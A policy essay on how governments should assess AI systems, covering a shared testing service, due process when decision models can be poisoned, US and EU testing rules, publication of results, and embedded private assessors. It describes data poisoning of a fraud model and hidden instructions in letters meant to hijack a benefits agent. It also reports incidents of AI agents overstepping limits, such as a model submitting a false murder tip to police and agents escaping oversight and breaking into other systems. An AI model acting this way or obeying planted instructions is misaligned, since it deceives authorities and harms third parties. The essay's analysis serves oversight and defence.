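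A shared service would be much cheaper than a team in every agency. If each of the about 433 high-impact uses in the 2025 US inventory needed one assessment a year, and each assessment took a specialist 12 weeks, the work would require 118 specialists working 44 weeks a year. At $400,000 each, they would cost about $47 million a year, compared with $800 million for five specialists at each of 400 agencies. Assessing the 110 reclassified uses as well would raise the total to about $59 million. The 12 weeks are a guess, but even if each assessment took four times as long, assessing the 433 uses would cost less than a quarter of the $800 million.

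Recruiting specialists would be the harder part. The service would need about as many as the UK AI Security Institute has technical staff, and it would compete with that kind of body for some of the same recruits. It could start with systems that decide who gets paid or that can act without a clerk, and turn to internal search tools later.

Specialist institutes are unlikely to take requests from a benefits office. CAISI, as CAISSI was then called, told NIST's January workshop that it had worked with at least six other agencies on tests, but those tests concerned national security. The shared service could collect questions from many departments and pass the most important ones to the institutes, such as whether a language model that 30 of the departments rent has become easier to hijack since its last update.

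Suppose the provider gives the office 30 days' notice of a new model. The office's staff tell the shared service and confirm that the agent's permissions will stay the same. The service uploads the old test letters again, along with new ones written for the new model, and checks whether a specialist institute has published anything about that model. If the provider withdraws the old model before the results arrive, the office can let the agent suggest changes to claimants' files but have a clerk enter each one.

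## Due process when a decision system can be attacked

Due process is the right to notice, reasons and a fair chance to contest a decision by a public authority. An attack on a model can undermine this right because the person it harms may have no way to find out about it.

Suppose the benefits office also scores people who already receive the allowance, and suspends payment when a score is above 5.0. A corrupt investigator marks 50 honest past claims from former employees of one laundry as fraudulent, planning to take bribes from the people whose payments stop. After the office next retrains the model, a woman who used to work at the laundry scores 6.1 and loses her income while the office investigates. She can prove that her medical letter is genuine, but she doesn't know about the false labels that raised her score.

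One argument for giving public agencies the capacity to assess their models starts from her position:

1. A person may contest the grounds of a decision against them.
2. If a model supplied the grounds, its integrity is one of them.
3. Only the agency can show that the model's integrity is intact.
4. An agency that cannot assess its model therefore cannot give the person a fair hearing.

The best-known court cases on automated evidence were about error or secrecy, not attacks, so they support this argument only in part.

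### Secret scores in Houston

Houston's school district evaluated teachers partly by value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. It could dismiss teachers with low scores, and Courthouse News reports that it aimed to dismiss 85% of those it rated ineffective. A private company, the SAS Institute, calculated the scores and kept its algorithms secret from both the district and the teachers. According to Education Week (2017), the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

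In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether this secrecy violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take away a person's property without due process. Property can include a public employee's job or a benefit that someone already receives. The court let the teachers' claim go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check their scores, and the district settled before a final judgment. The American Federation of Teachers, which was on the winning side, announced that Houston would in practice stop using the scores to dismiss teachers because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard. That explanation fits the facts, despite the union's interest in the case.

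The case supports a right to contest the grounds of a decision, including a calculated score. It also shows that the premise about who can prove a model's integrity is too strong, because only SAS, not the district, could verify the scores.

Correcting a score was difficult too. The district had told teachers that fixing one teacher's data would require rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could change their colleagues' scores. The benefits office would have the same problem if it removed the 50 false labels and retrained its model, because the scores of some people with no connection to the laundry would then cross 5.0.

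Due process does not require a model to be accurate. Midpage's *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a summary of the case, lists an earlier Tennessee decision that upheld a similar scoring system as a blunt but permissible tool. An agency may therefore be allowed to use a mediocre model as long as people can challenge the resulting decisions.

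### Source code in State v. Pickett

The program TrueAllele estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Prosecutors in New Jersey wanted to use its results against Corey Pickett, whose lawyers asked to see the source code. The developer, Cybergenetics, objected that the code was a trade secret, and the trial court refused the lawyers' request.

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court reversed that decision. The ruling allowed an independent expert to examine the code before the hearing on whether the DNA evidence was admissible, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021). The court pointed to errors in other forensic software and wrote that "fundamental due process and fairness demand access", according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett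 Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. LexBlog quotes the court's warning that without the code, a defendant's right to present a complete defence "may be substantially compromised".

The ruling had a precedent. MDMC's *New Jersey Appellate Division Compels Discovery of Source Code* notes that in 2008 the New Jersey Supreme Court had required a breathalyser manufacturer to disclose its code. Experts who reviewed that code found an error that could affect the result when a driver had to give a third breath sample.

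*Pickett* helps the laundry worker less than it might seem. Her problem is in the model's weights, and the code that trained the model would look normal. Her expert would need the weights, the training labels and permission to run the model. Courts also generally give people in benefit disputes, like her, less access than criminal defendants.

Even Pickett had to show a particular need for the code. A claimant who can say only that somebody might have poisoned the model would probably fail that test, and she cannot find better evidence without the access she is asking for.

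### The Dutch SyRI judgment and the Post Office scandal

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined records from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law authorising it violated the right to private life. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the people flagged nor the court could check how the system worked.

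The court also found that being flagged significantly affected a person's private life, even though a flag had no direct legal consequences. This weakens any defence by the benefits office that a fraud score only tells investigators where to look. But the case was about privacy law, and the court did not decide what a fair hearing would require.

The British Post Office scandal is the closest case to an attack. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its local branches. When Horizon showed missing money, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, many of them for theft or false accounting.

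In 2019 the High Court in London found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. A dishonest employee with that access could have framed a sub-postmaster, although the scandal itself is about bugs and the failure to disclose them.

English courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Sub-postmasters rarely had such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and strongly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems.

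A person accused because of a false figure needs somebody to examine the system, whether a bug or an attacker produced the figure. Bugs tend to affect many people, who can eventually compare their experiences, as the sub-postmasters did, but an attacker can choose a single victim and try to hide the evidence. Courts may therefore need to order an examination on weaker initial evidence for a suspected attack than for a bug, and none of these four cases establishes that they would.

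### A narrower argument

The cases suggest that a model's integrity is one of the grounds for a decision only if the agency relied on the model's output. When the office suspends the laundry worker because she scored 6.1, it relies on the score. But if an investigator later proves from bank records that she had a full-time job all along, the final refusal is based on those records, and she can contest them without knowing anything about the model.

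Besides the agency, a supplier or an independent expert can examine a model if they have access, though the agency may have to secure that access in its contract.

Finally, an agency that cannot vouch for its model can still hold a fair hearing by disregarding the model's score. The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that an agency must justify a decision by other evidence if it uses a model's output against someone and nobody independent of the supplier can check that output. Agencies can either assess their models or rely on them less. Most of the specialists at the workshop described by Musser and colleagues had serious reservations about using AI at all for at least some high-risk decisions.

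### The three factors of Mathews v. Eldridge

US courts decide how much procedure a person is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case also cited in the Houston case. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Court weighed his private interest, the risk of error and the probable value of further safeguards, and the cost to the public. It ruled that the government could stop his payments before holding a hearing, because he had already been able to answer the evidence in writing and would receive back pay if he won.

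The private interest is the laundry worker's allowance of $1,000 a month. In 1970 the Supreme Court required a hearing before the government cut off welfare, since people on welfare may have nothing else to live on. It later treated disability benefits differently because they did not depend on financial need. The laundry worker's interest is therefore strongest if the allowance goes only to people without other means.

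**The risk of error and the value of safeguards.** Suppose the office suspends 2,000 people a year during three-month investigations, and 600 turn out to be honest. If having a clerk check the facts before each suspension, without seeing the score, prevented half of these mistakes, 300 people would avoid a three-month wait for $3,000 that the office owed them. In Eldridge's case, the Court thought errors fairly unlikely because the decision depended mainly on reports by medical specialists. A person can challenge a doctor's report with another doctor's opinion, but has no comparable way to challenge a score of 6.1.

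At $40 a case, the clerks' checks would cost the public $80,000. If the checks took a week, the office would also pay about $230 each to the 1,400 people who were not entitled to the money, or roughly $320,000, and might recover only some of it. A yearly security assessment that took a specialist 12 weeks would add about $109,000, or $55 per suspension, if employing the specialist cost a total of $400,000 a year.

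With these invented but plausible figures, the clerk's check seems well worth its cost. The case for the security assessment is weaker, because the Court held that procedures should suit typical cases rather than rare exceptions. If attacks caused only five of the 2,000 suspensions, the office could reasonably argue that these were rare exceptions. But an office that has never assessed its model does not know whether the number is five or 500, and poisoned labels keep harming people until somebody removes them.

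### A false tip about a murder

A false statement can also enter public records without an attack. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip's supposed witness recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page.

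According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but did not rule out filling in and sending a form. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on 7 October. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached the homicide investigators. They called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

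Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". That is fair for this tip, since nobody acted on it. But the police have not explained why it went to spam, so it is unclear whether a filter would stop another. Nobody at Anthropic meant to deceive the police, but a person with a grudge could use an agent to send 50 differently worded false tips about a neighbour.

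If the tip had got through, a detective might have noted in a suspect's file that a witness saw a man matching his description near the scene. During the 81 days before the police learned the truth, an officer could have copied the note into a search warrant application without mentioning that it came from a web form. Another AI system that summarised the file might have counted several automated tips as independent sightings.

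US law gives suspects some protection. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip that someone was carrying a gun did not by itself justify stopping and searching him. Prosecutors must also disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, which could include a company's admission that its model had invented a tip. But disclosure works only if the police can still match the admission to the tip it concerns. Police therefore need to record how each tip arrived, whether an officer has spoken to the sender, and which later documents rely on it. Until an officer has confirmed that the sender exists, the tip should stay out of any suspect's file.

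### Disclosure that helps attackers

The Dutch government defended SyRI's secrecy by arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew the indicators. This is a real risk, because if the benefits office published the 100 weights of its fraud model, it would help a fraud ring as much as a stolen copy would.

People who appeal mostly need different information from people who cheat. The laundry worker wants to know what wrongly raised her score, whereas a fraudster wants to know what lowers one. Telling her that her former employer was the main reason for the suspension lets her respond and gives a fraudster little help. The risk grows if every letter includes exact numbers. In a linear model, dividing the amount a feature added to a score by the feature's value gives its weight, so a ring that collected enough letters could gradually reconstruct the model.

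Deciding what to disclose is harder when the office knows about a weakness but cannot fix it. Musser and colleagues expect organisations to leave AI systems with such weaknesses in service, and urge developers and users of high-risk systems to make transparency a priority. If the weakness could have raised a claimant's score, the office should tell that claimant about it, even if it does not publish the details. If the weakness can only lower scores, it could not have caused the suspension, so keeping it secret does not harm the claimant.

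### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What the laundry worker could learn or gain | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A decision based on the facts of her own case | The poisoned model stays in use |
| Logs kept as evidence | Which version of the model scored her, on what information, and whether anyone changed the record | The logs can be accurate even if the training labels are false |
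| Closed inspection by her own expert | Whether false labels raised her score | She has to pay the expert |
| Inspection by a court's expert | The same, in a finding that other claimants could also use | Everyone depends on one person's judgement |

A closed inspection protects the model's secrets only if the expert has good reason to keep them. The court in *Pickett* wrote that a protective order must have "teeth", and Criminal Legal News lists the penalties the court had in mind, including suspension of a licence and criminal contempt. In benefit cases, the expert's fee is a bigger obstacle. Two weeks' work at the specialist rate above would cost about $18,000, or a year and a half of the woman's allowance. The court or tribunal could appoint an expert to examine the model once for everybody whose payments it had stopped.

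The expert could retrain the fraud model once for each investigator, leaving out that investigator's labels. With 30 investigators, this takes minutes because the model is small and linear. If the woman's score falls from 6.1 to 3.9 without one investigator's labels, those labels caused her suspension, and the expert can recheck the cases behind them. Retraining a large language model this way would be far too expensive, so a decision that relied on one would need other evidence.

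Logs are easy to keep, but they help only if someone examines them. Detailed records of Horizon transactions existed, yet in many prosecutions the Post Office never obtained them. The benefits office should keep the information it scored, the score and a copy of that version of the model until the time for appeals has passed, so that an expert can score the claim again. A different result would suggest that someone had altered the record or the model.

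An appeal could start from the structured argument that Leslie and colleagues propose, because the argument is meant to be clear to the people an AI system affects. But the team behind the system judges its own work when it writes the argument, so an appellant should still be able to question the evidence.

Human review would help the laundry worker fastest, if the reviewer checks the facts before seeing the score. It can also reveal a problem with the model. If reviewers normally clear 30% of suspended claimants but clear 18 of the 20 who used to work at one laundry, the office has a good reason to inspect the labels. The claimants would also have the specific evidence that a court might demand before letting their expert see the model.

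## Who should assess AI systems, and who should see the results

The contractor that built the benefits office's fraud model must let testers examine the model if its contract requires it. The developers of the largest language models mostly decide who may test their models and what the testers may publish. In 2026 governments began to challenge this, but politicians disagreed about whether to require testing, whether to publish the results and how much of the work to leave to private assessors.

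### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

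The classified process measures a model's hacking ability, so the benefits office could not use its results to judge how easily an applicant's letter could hijack the office's agent.

The administration finished the framework by early August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the contents, the framework covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, and it defines neither condition clearly. Officials from several bodies share the work of reviewing models. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release, which is sensible because testing an early prototype may reveal little about the final product. The framework leaves out open-weight models, although testing these before release would be especially useful because nobody can recall them afterward.

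### Voluntary or compulsory testing

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that testers learn most from developers who want to help. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* attributes good evaluation to sustained collaboration between industry, government and researchers. In one case that supports this view, OpenAI gave British testers unreleased prototypes and switched off some of its defences so that the testers could examine others. A developer under a legal order might hand over only what the law listed and send no engineer to explain it.

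The obvious weakness of voluntary cooperation is that a developer can stop. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. The coalition wants binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. It points to that summer's incidents, in which models escaped human oversight and broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents show that companies need outside scrutiny, but a compulsory test before release might not have prevented them, since the Hugging Face intrusion began during a developer's own internal test.

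Voluntary testing can also become compulsory in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the order's review periods and trusted partners could become something companies feel obliged to accept. The government had also shown that it could compel companies directly. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), written by five senators and published by Senator Gillibrand's office, describes what happened ten days after Trump signed the order. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later.

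A benefits office whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost the agent without warning. The senators say the concern behind the withdrawal turned out to be a narrow jailbreak. If one jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, the government could withdraw almost any model it chose. The senators therefore asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk and how a company can challenge a decision. They want Congress to put the process into law. Their letter is good evidence that the US government already compels companies under rules that nobody outside government can read, so the choice is no longer simply whether to compel companies or leave them free.

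Several proposals would replace this with a statute. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Other senators have discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The coalition behind the September letter opposes giving up strong state laws for weaker federal ones. According to IAPP, OpenAI has lobbied for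 mandatory national requirements, though a large developer can afford compliance more easily than a small rival can.

A duty of care would require less of the government than testing every model, because the developer would supply the evidence. But the Commerce Department would still need someone who could tell good evidence from bad.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House on 13 October about the need for expertise. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they want CAISSI to have the money and specialists to keep pace with new models. They also want the centre and the Department of Energy's National Laboratories to be able to test models independently, with qualified private testers adding to this work. Six days earlier, Cantwell had gone further with a framework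 of her own. It calls for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, Stiffler (2026) reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*.

Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but UK AISI still had no legal right of access to models in autumn 2026. A law could grant that right and also protect the institute from British ministers, for instance by requiring it to publish its findings. This protection would not depend on the US government, as access to American models would.

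### What the EU already requires

The EU's AI Act imposes security duties on two groups. The first is providers of "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. The office's fraud model would probably count, because a high score can stop somebody's payments. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities and mentions data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

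The other group is developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must attack their own models in tests, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. The high-risk duties were also due to start that month, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems such as the fraud model and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring their older systems into line.

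Compulsory testing may not be independent. For most high-risk systems, including those that decide on benefits, the Act lets the provider check its own compliance. The contractor could therefore test its own fraud model, find that it meets Article 15 and sell it to the office without any outsider having tried to attack it.

The European approach covers systems that the American proposals miss. A bill that applies above a threshold of computing power would not cover a fraud model with 100 features, however many people's income depended on it. The EU classifies such a model by its use.

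The events of 2026 support a legal minimum of access to the largest models, though developers could offer more. The Commerce Department's directive and the White House's 17-day block on British testing show that governments can change voluntary arrangements suddenly. A statute would not prevent every such change, but it would require officials to give reasons that a court could examine.

### What the United States stopped publishing

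In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause public reports of its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, and adds that the centre was expected to keep testing models internally.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, objected in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He wrote that open findings help researchers and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible".

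The centre still publishes some of its work, although an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported on 8 November that it had stopped publishing its research. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed six days later. An assessment of GLM-5.3 followed on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic staff. After the Associated Press story, the centre released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability a model gives its user.

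All three evaluations were of Chinese models. In a letter, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cites press reports that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models and had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. The published summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment is consistent with the first claim, since it covers capabilities, safeguards and security but lists no finding on censorship.

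| Information | Status after the June instruction |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of Chinese models | Three published between July and September |
| Guidance on testing methods and incidents | Published |
| Evaluations devoted to an American model | None published |
| Findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship | Withheld, according to press reports |
| Documents about agreements with developers | Removed, according to press reports |
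| The executive order's benchmark and threshold | Classified |
| The voluntary framework | Unclassified but unpublished |

The lack of evaluations of American models was not new. The last such evaluation on NIST's list of the centre's work dates from before June 2025, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. Since then it has published evaluations of Chinese models, such as *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* from November 2025, which include American models mainly for comparison. When the centre found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, the public learned the details from the product's developer, OpenAI. The June instruction therefore probably changed less than the headlines suggested. Outsiders cannot tell how many finished reports the centre has withheld.

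This pattern gives buyers uneven information. The benefits office could read in detail how well Kimi K3 attacks a simulated company network. The model completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The office is more likely to rent an American model, but it would find no comparable public report on how well that model resists attack.

### Secret or public results

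Secrecy is easiest to defend for working attacks, since criminals could use a published prompt for years if nobody can fully fix the weakness. Similarly, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that detailed benchmarks of hacking skill could help malicious people evaluate and improve their own systems.

The rules of the process should still be public. The voluntary framework is not classified, but a White House official, speaking of unclassified documents in general, told Axios, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry does not know which models the framework covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners will be. Without that information, a small developer cannot prepare for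 a review, and a customer cannot tell whether officials treat competing models alike. After the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for records about the framework, the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues for testing powerful systems against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Taylor, described as having established the US centre, thinks the ability to check AI systems is falling further behind what they can do. Developers could train their models on the questions in a fully public benchmark, so testers can publish only the method and a few sample questions.

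British practice suggests that a government can publish a good deal about an American model without helping attackers. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, which led other countries to ask for advice, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In July the institute published early lessons from attacking the systems that leading AI companies use to monitor their own models. There is no sign that criminals benefited from either publication, though any who did would have had little reason to disclose it.

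For the benefits office's agent, a public report could give the details that a buyer should demand from any supplier's tests, and the number of test letters that succeeded. The office would share the letters only with the provider and other agencies that use similar agents. Even the public report could help fraudsters, who would know to upload scans if it revealed that every successful letter was a scanned image. The office could withhold that detail while the provider tried to fix the weakness, but it should set a publication date in advance, because a weakness that nobody can fix would otherwise stay secret forever. Claimants whose payments the weakness may have stopped would need to know sooner.

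### Embedded private assessors

A government can order its own testers to keep quiet, as the June instruction showed. Private assessors are harder for a government to silence, but they depend on the company they assess.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

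OpenAI followed in November, taking on four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access, since people who work in a company every day can ask follow-up questions and notice things that nobody thought to send them. But METR has less authority. A bank examiner works for a public agency and the bank has no right to remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. METR can, however, publish its reports, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential by law.

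Limits on an assessment's scope may matter more than redactions. Suppose a provider lets an assessor study only how it monitors its own AI agents. Even if the assessor did this thoroughly and published everything, a benefits office using the provider's model would still not know whether the model obeys instructions hidden in letters. Readers can at least see a redaction if the report marks it, but even a short one can hide what a buyer needs to know. If a report stated that attacks succeeded only when requests passed to a second model, and the company removed that model's name as confidential, the office could not check whether its own documents reach that model.

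These arrangements are only weeks old, so it is too early to know how a damaging report would affect the assessor that wrote it. An assessor that lost access to two leading developers would lose much of its work, so it has a reason to be careful about criticising them. Having several assessors at one company helps, because removing the only one that had criticised the company would attract attention.

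### The argument for public capacity

If private assessors are skilled and have deep access, a government might not need testers of its own. The argument that it does goes as follows:

1. A vendor has an interest in the result when somebody tests its product.
2. A public body can use outside findings only if somebody on its staff can judge them.
3. Some tests require secrets that the state holds.
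4. Public bodies therefore need staff of their own who can assess AI systems.

Vendors can choose tests that flatter their own systems, as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro. This is a reason to use testers who are independent of the vendor, but they need not be civil servants. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (May 2026) accepted that experts from leading companies understand the technology best and asked the government to include independent research organisations and academics as well.

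Governments also have an interest in the results. A government that promotes its national AI industry may not welcome a bad result for a leading company, and an office that has spent its budget on an agent may not want to learn that the agent is unsafe. Outsiders therefore need to check the state's own work. UK AISI accepted this when it planned for METR to review the incident in which its test agents acted against people on the live internet.

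The best-supported premise is that the office needs someone competent to read test reports. A report of 300 failed attacks can easily mislead a reader who does not ask how many of them were different. The office could pay a second firm to review the first firm's report, but a public employee would still have to decide whom to believe. Outsiders can do nearly all the testing, since reading a report takes far fewer people than producing one. Public employees still need to do some, because people who never test anything gradually lose the ability to recognise a weak test.

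Some tests require state secrets, such as checking whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are correct. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* cites the government's specialists in cybersecurity, biological defence and nuclear security as the reason it should lead. But the testers need not be government employees, since private contractors run most of the National Laboratories with staff who hold security clearances. The need for secrets supports government control over only a small class of tests. Testing the benefits office's system requires no secrets, because anyone with a word processor can write a letter with a hidden instruction.

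Public bodies need enough staff to commission tests, judge the results and run some tests themselves. They can contract out much of the remaining work, but not the decision about how to act on the results. If a private assessor reports that an AI agent obeyed instructions in 3 of 300 test letters, an official still has to decide whether to keep the agent running and explain that decision to the people whose medical files it can open.
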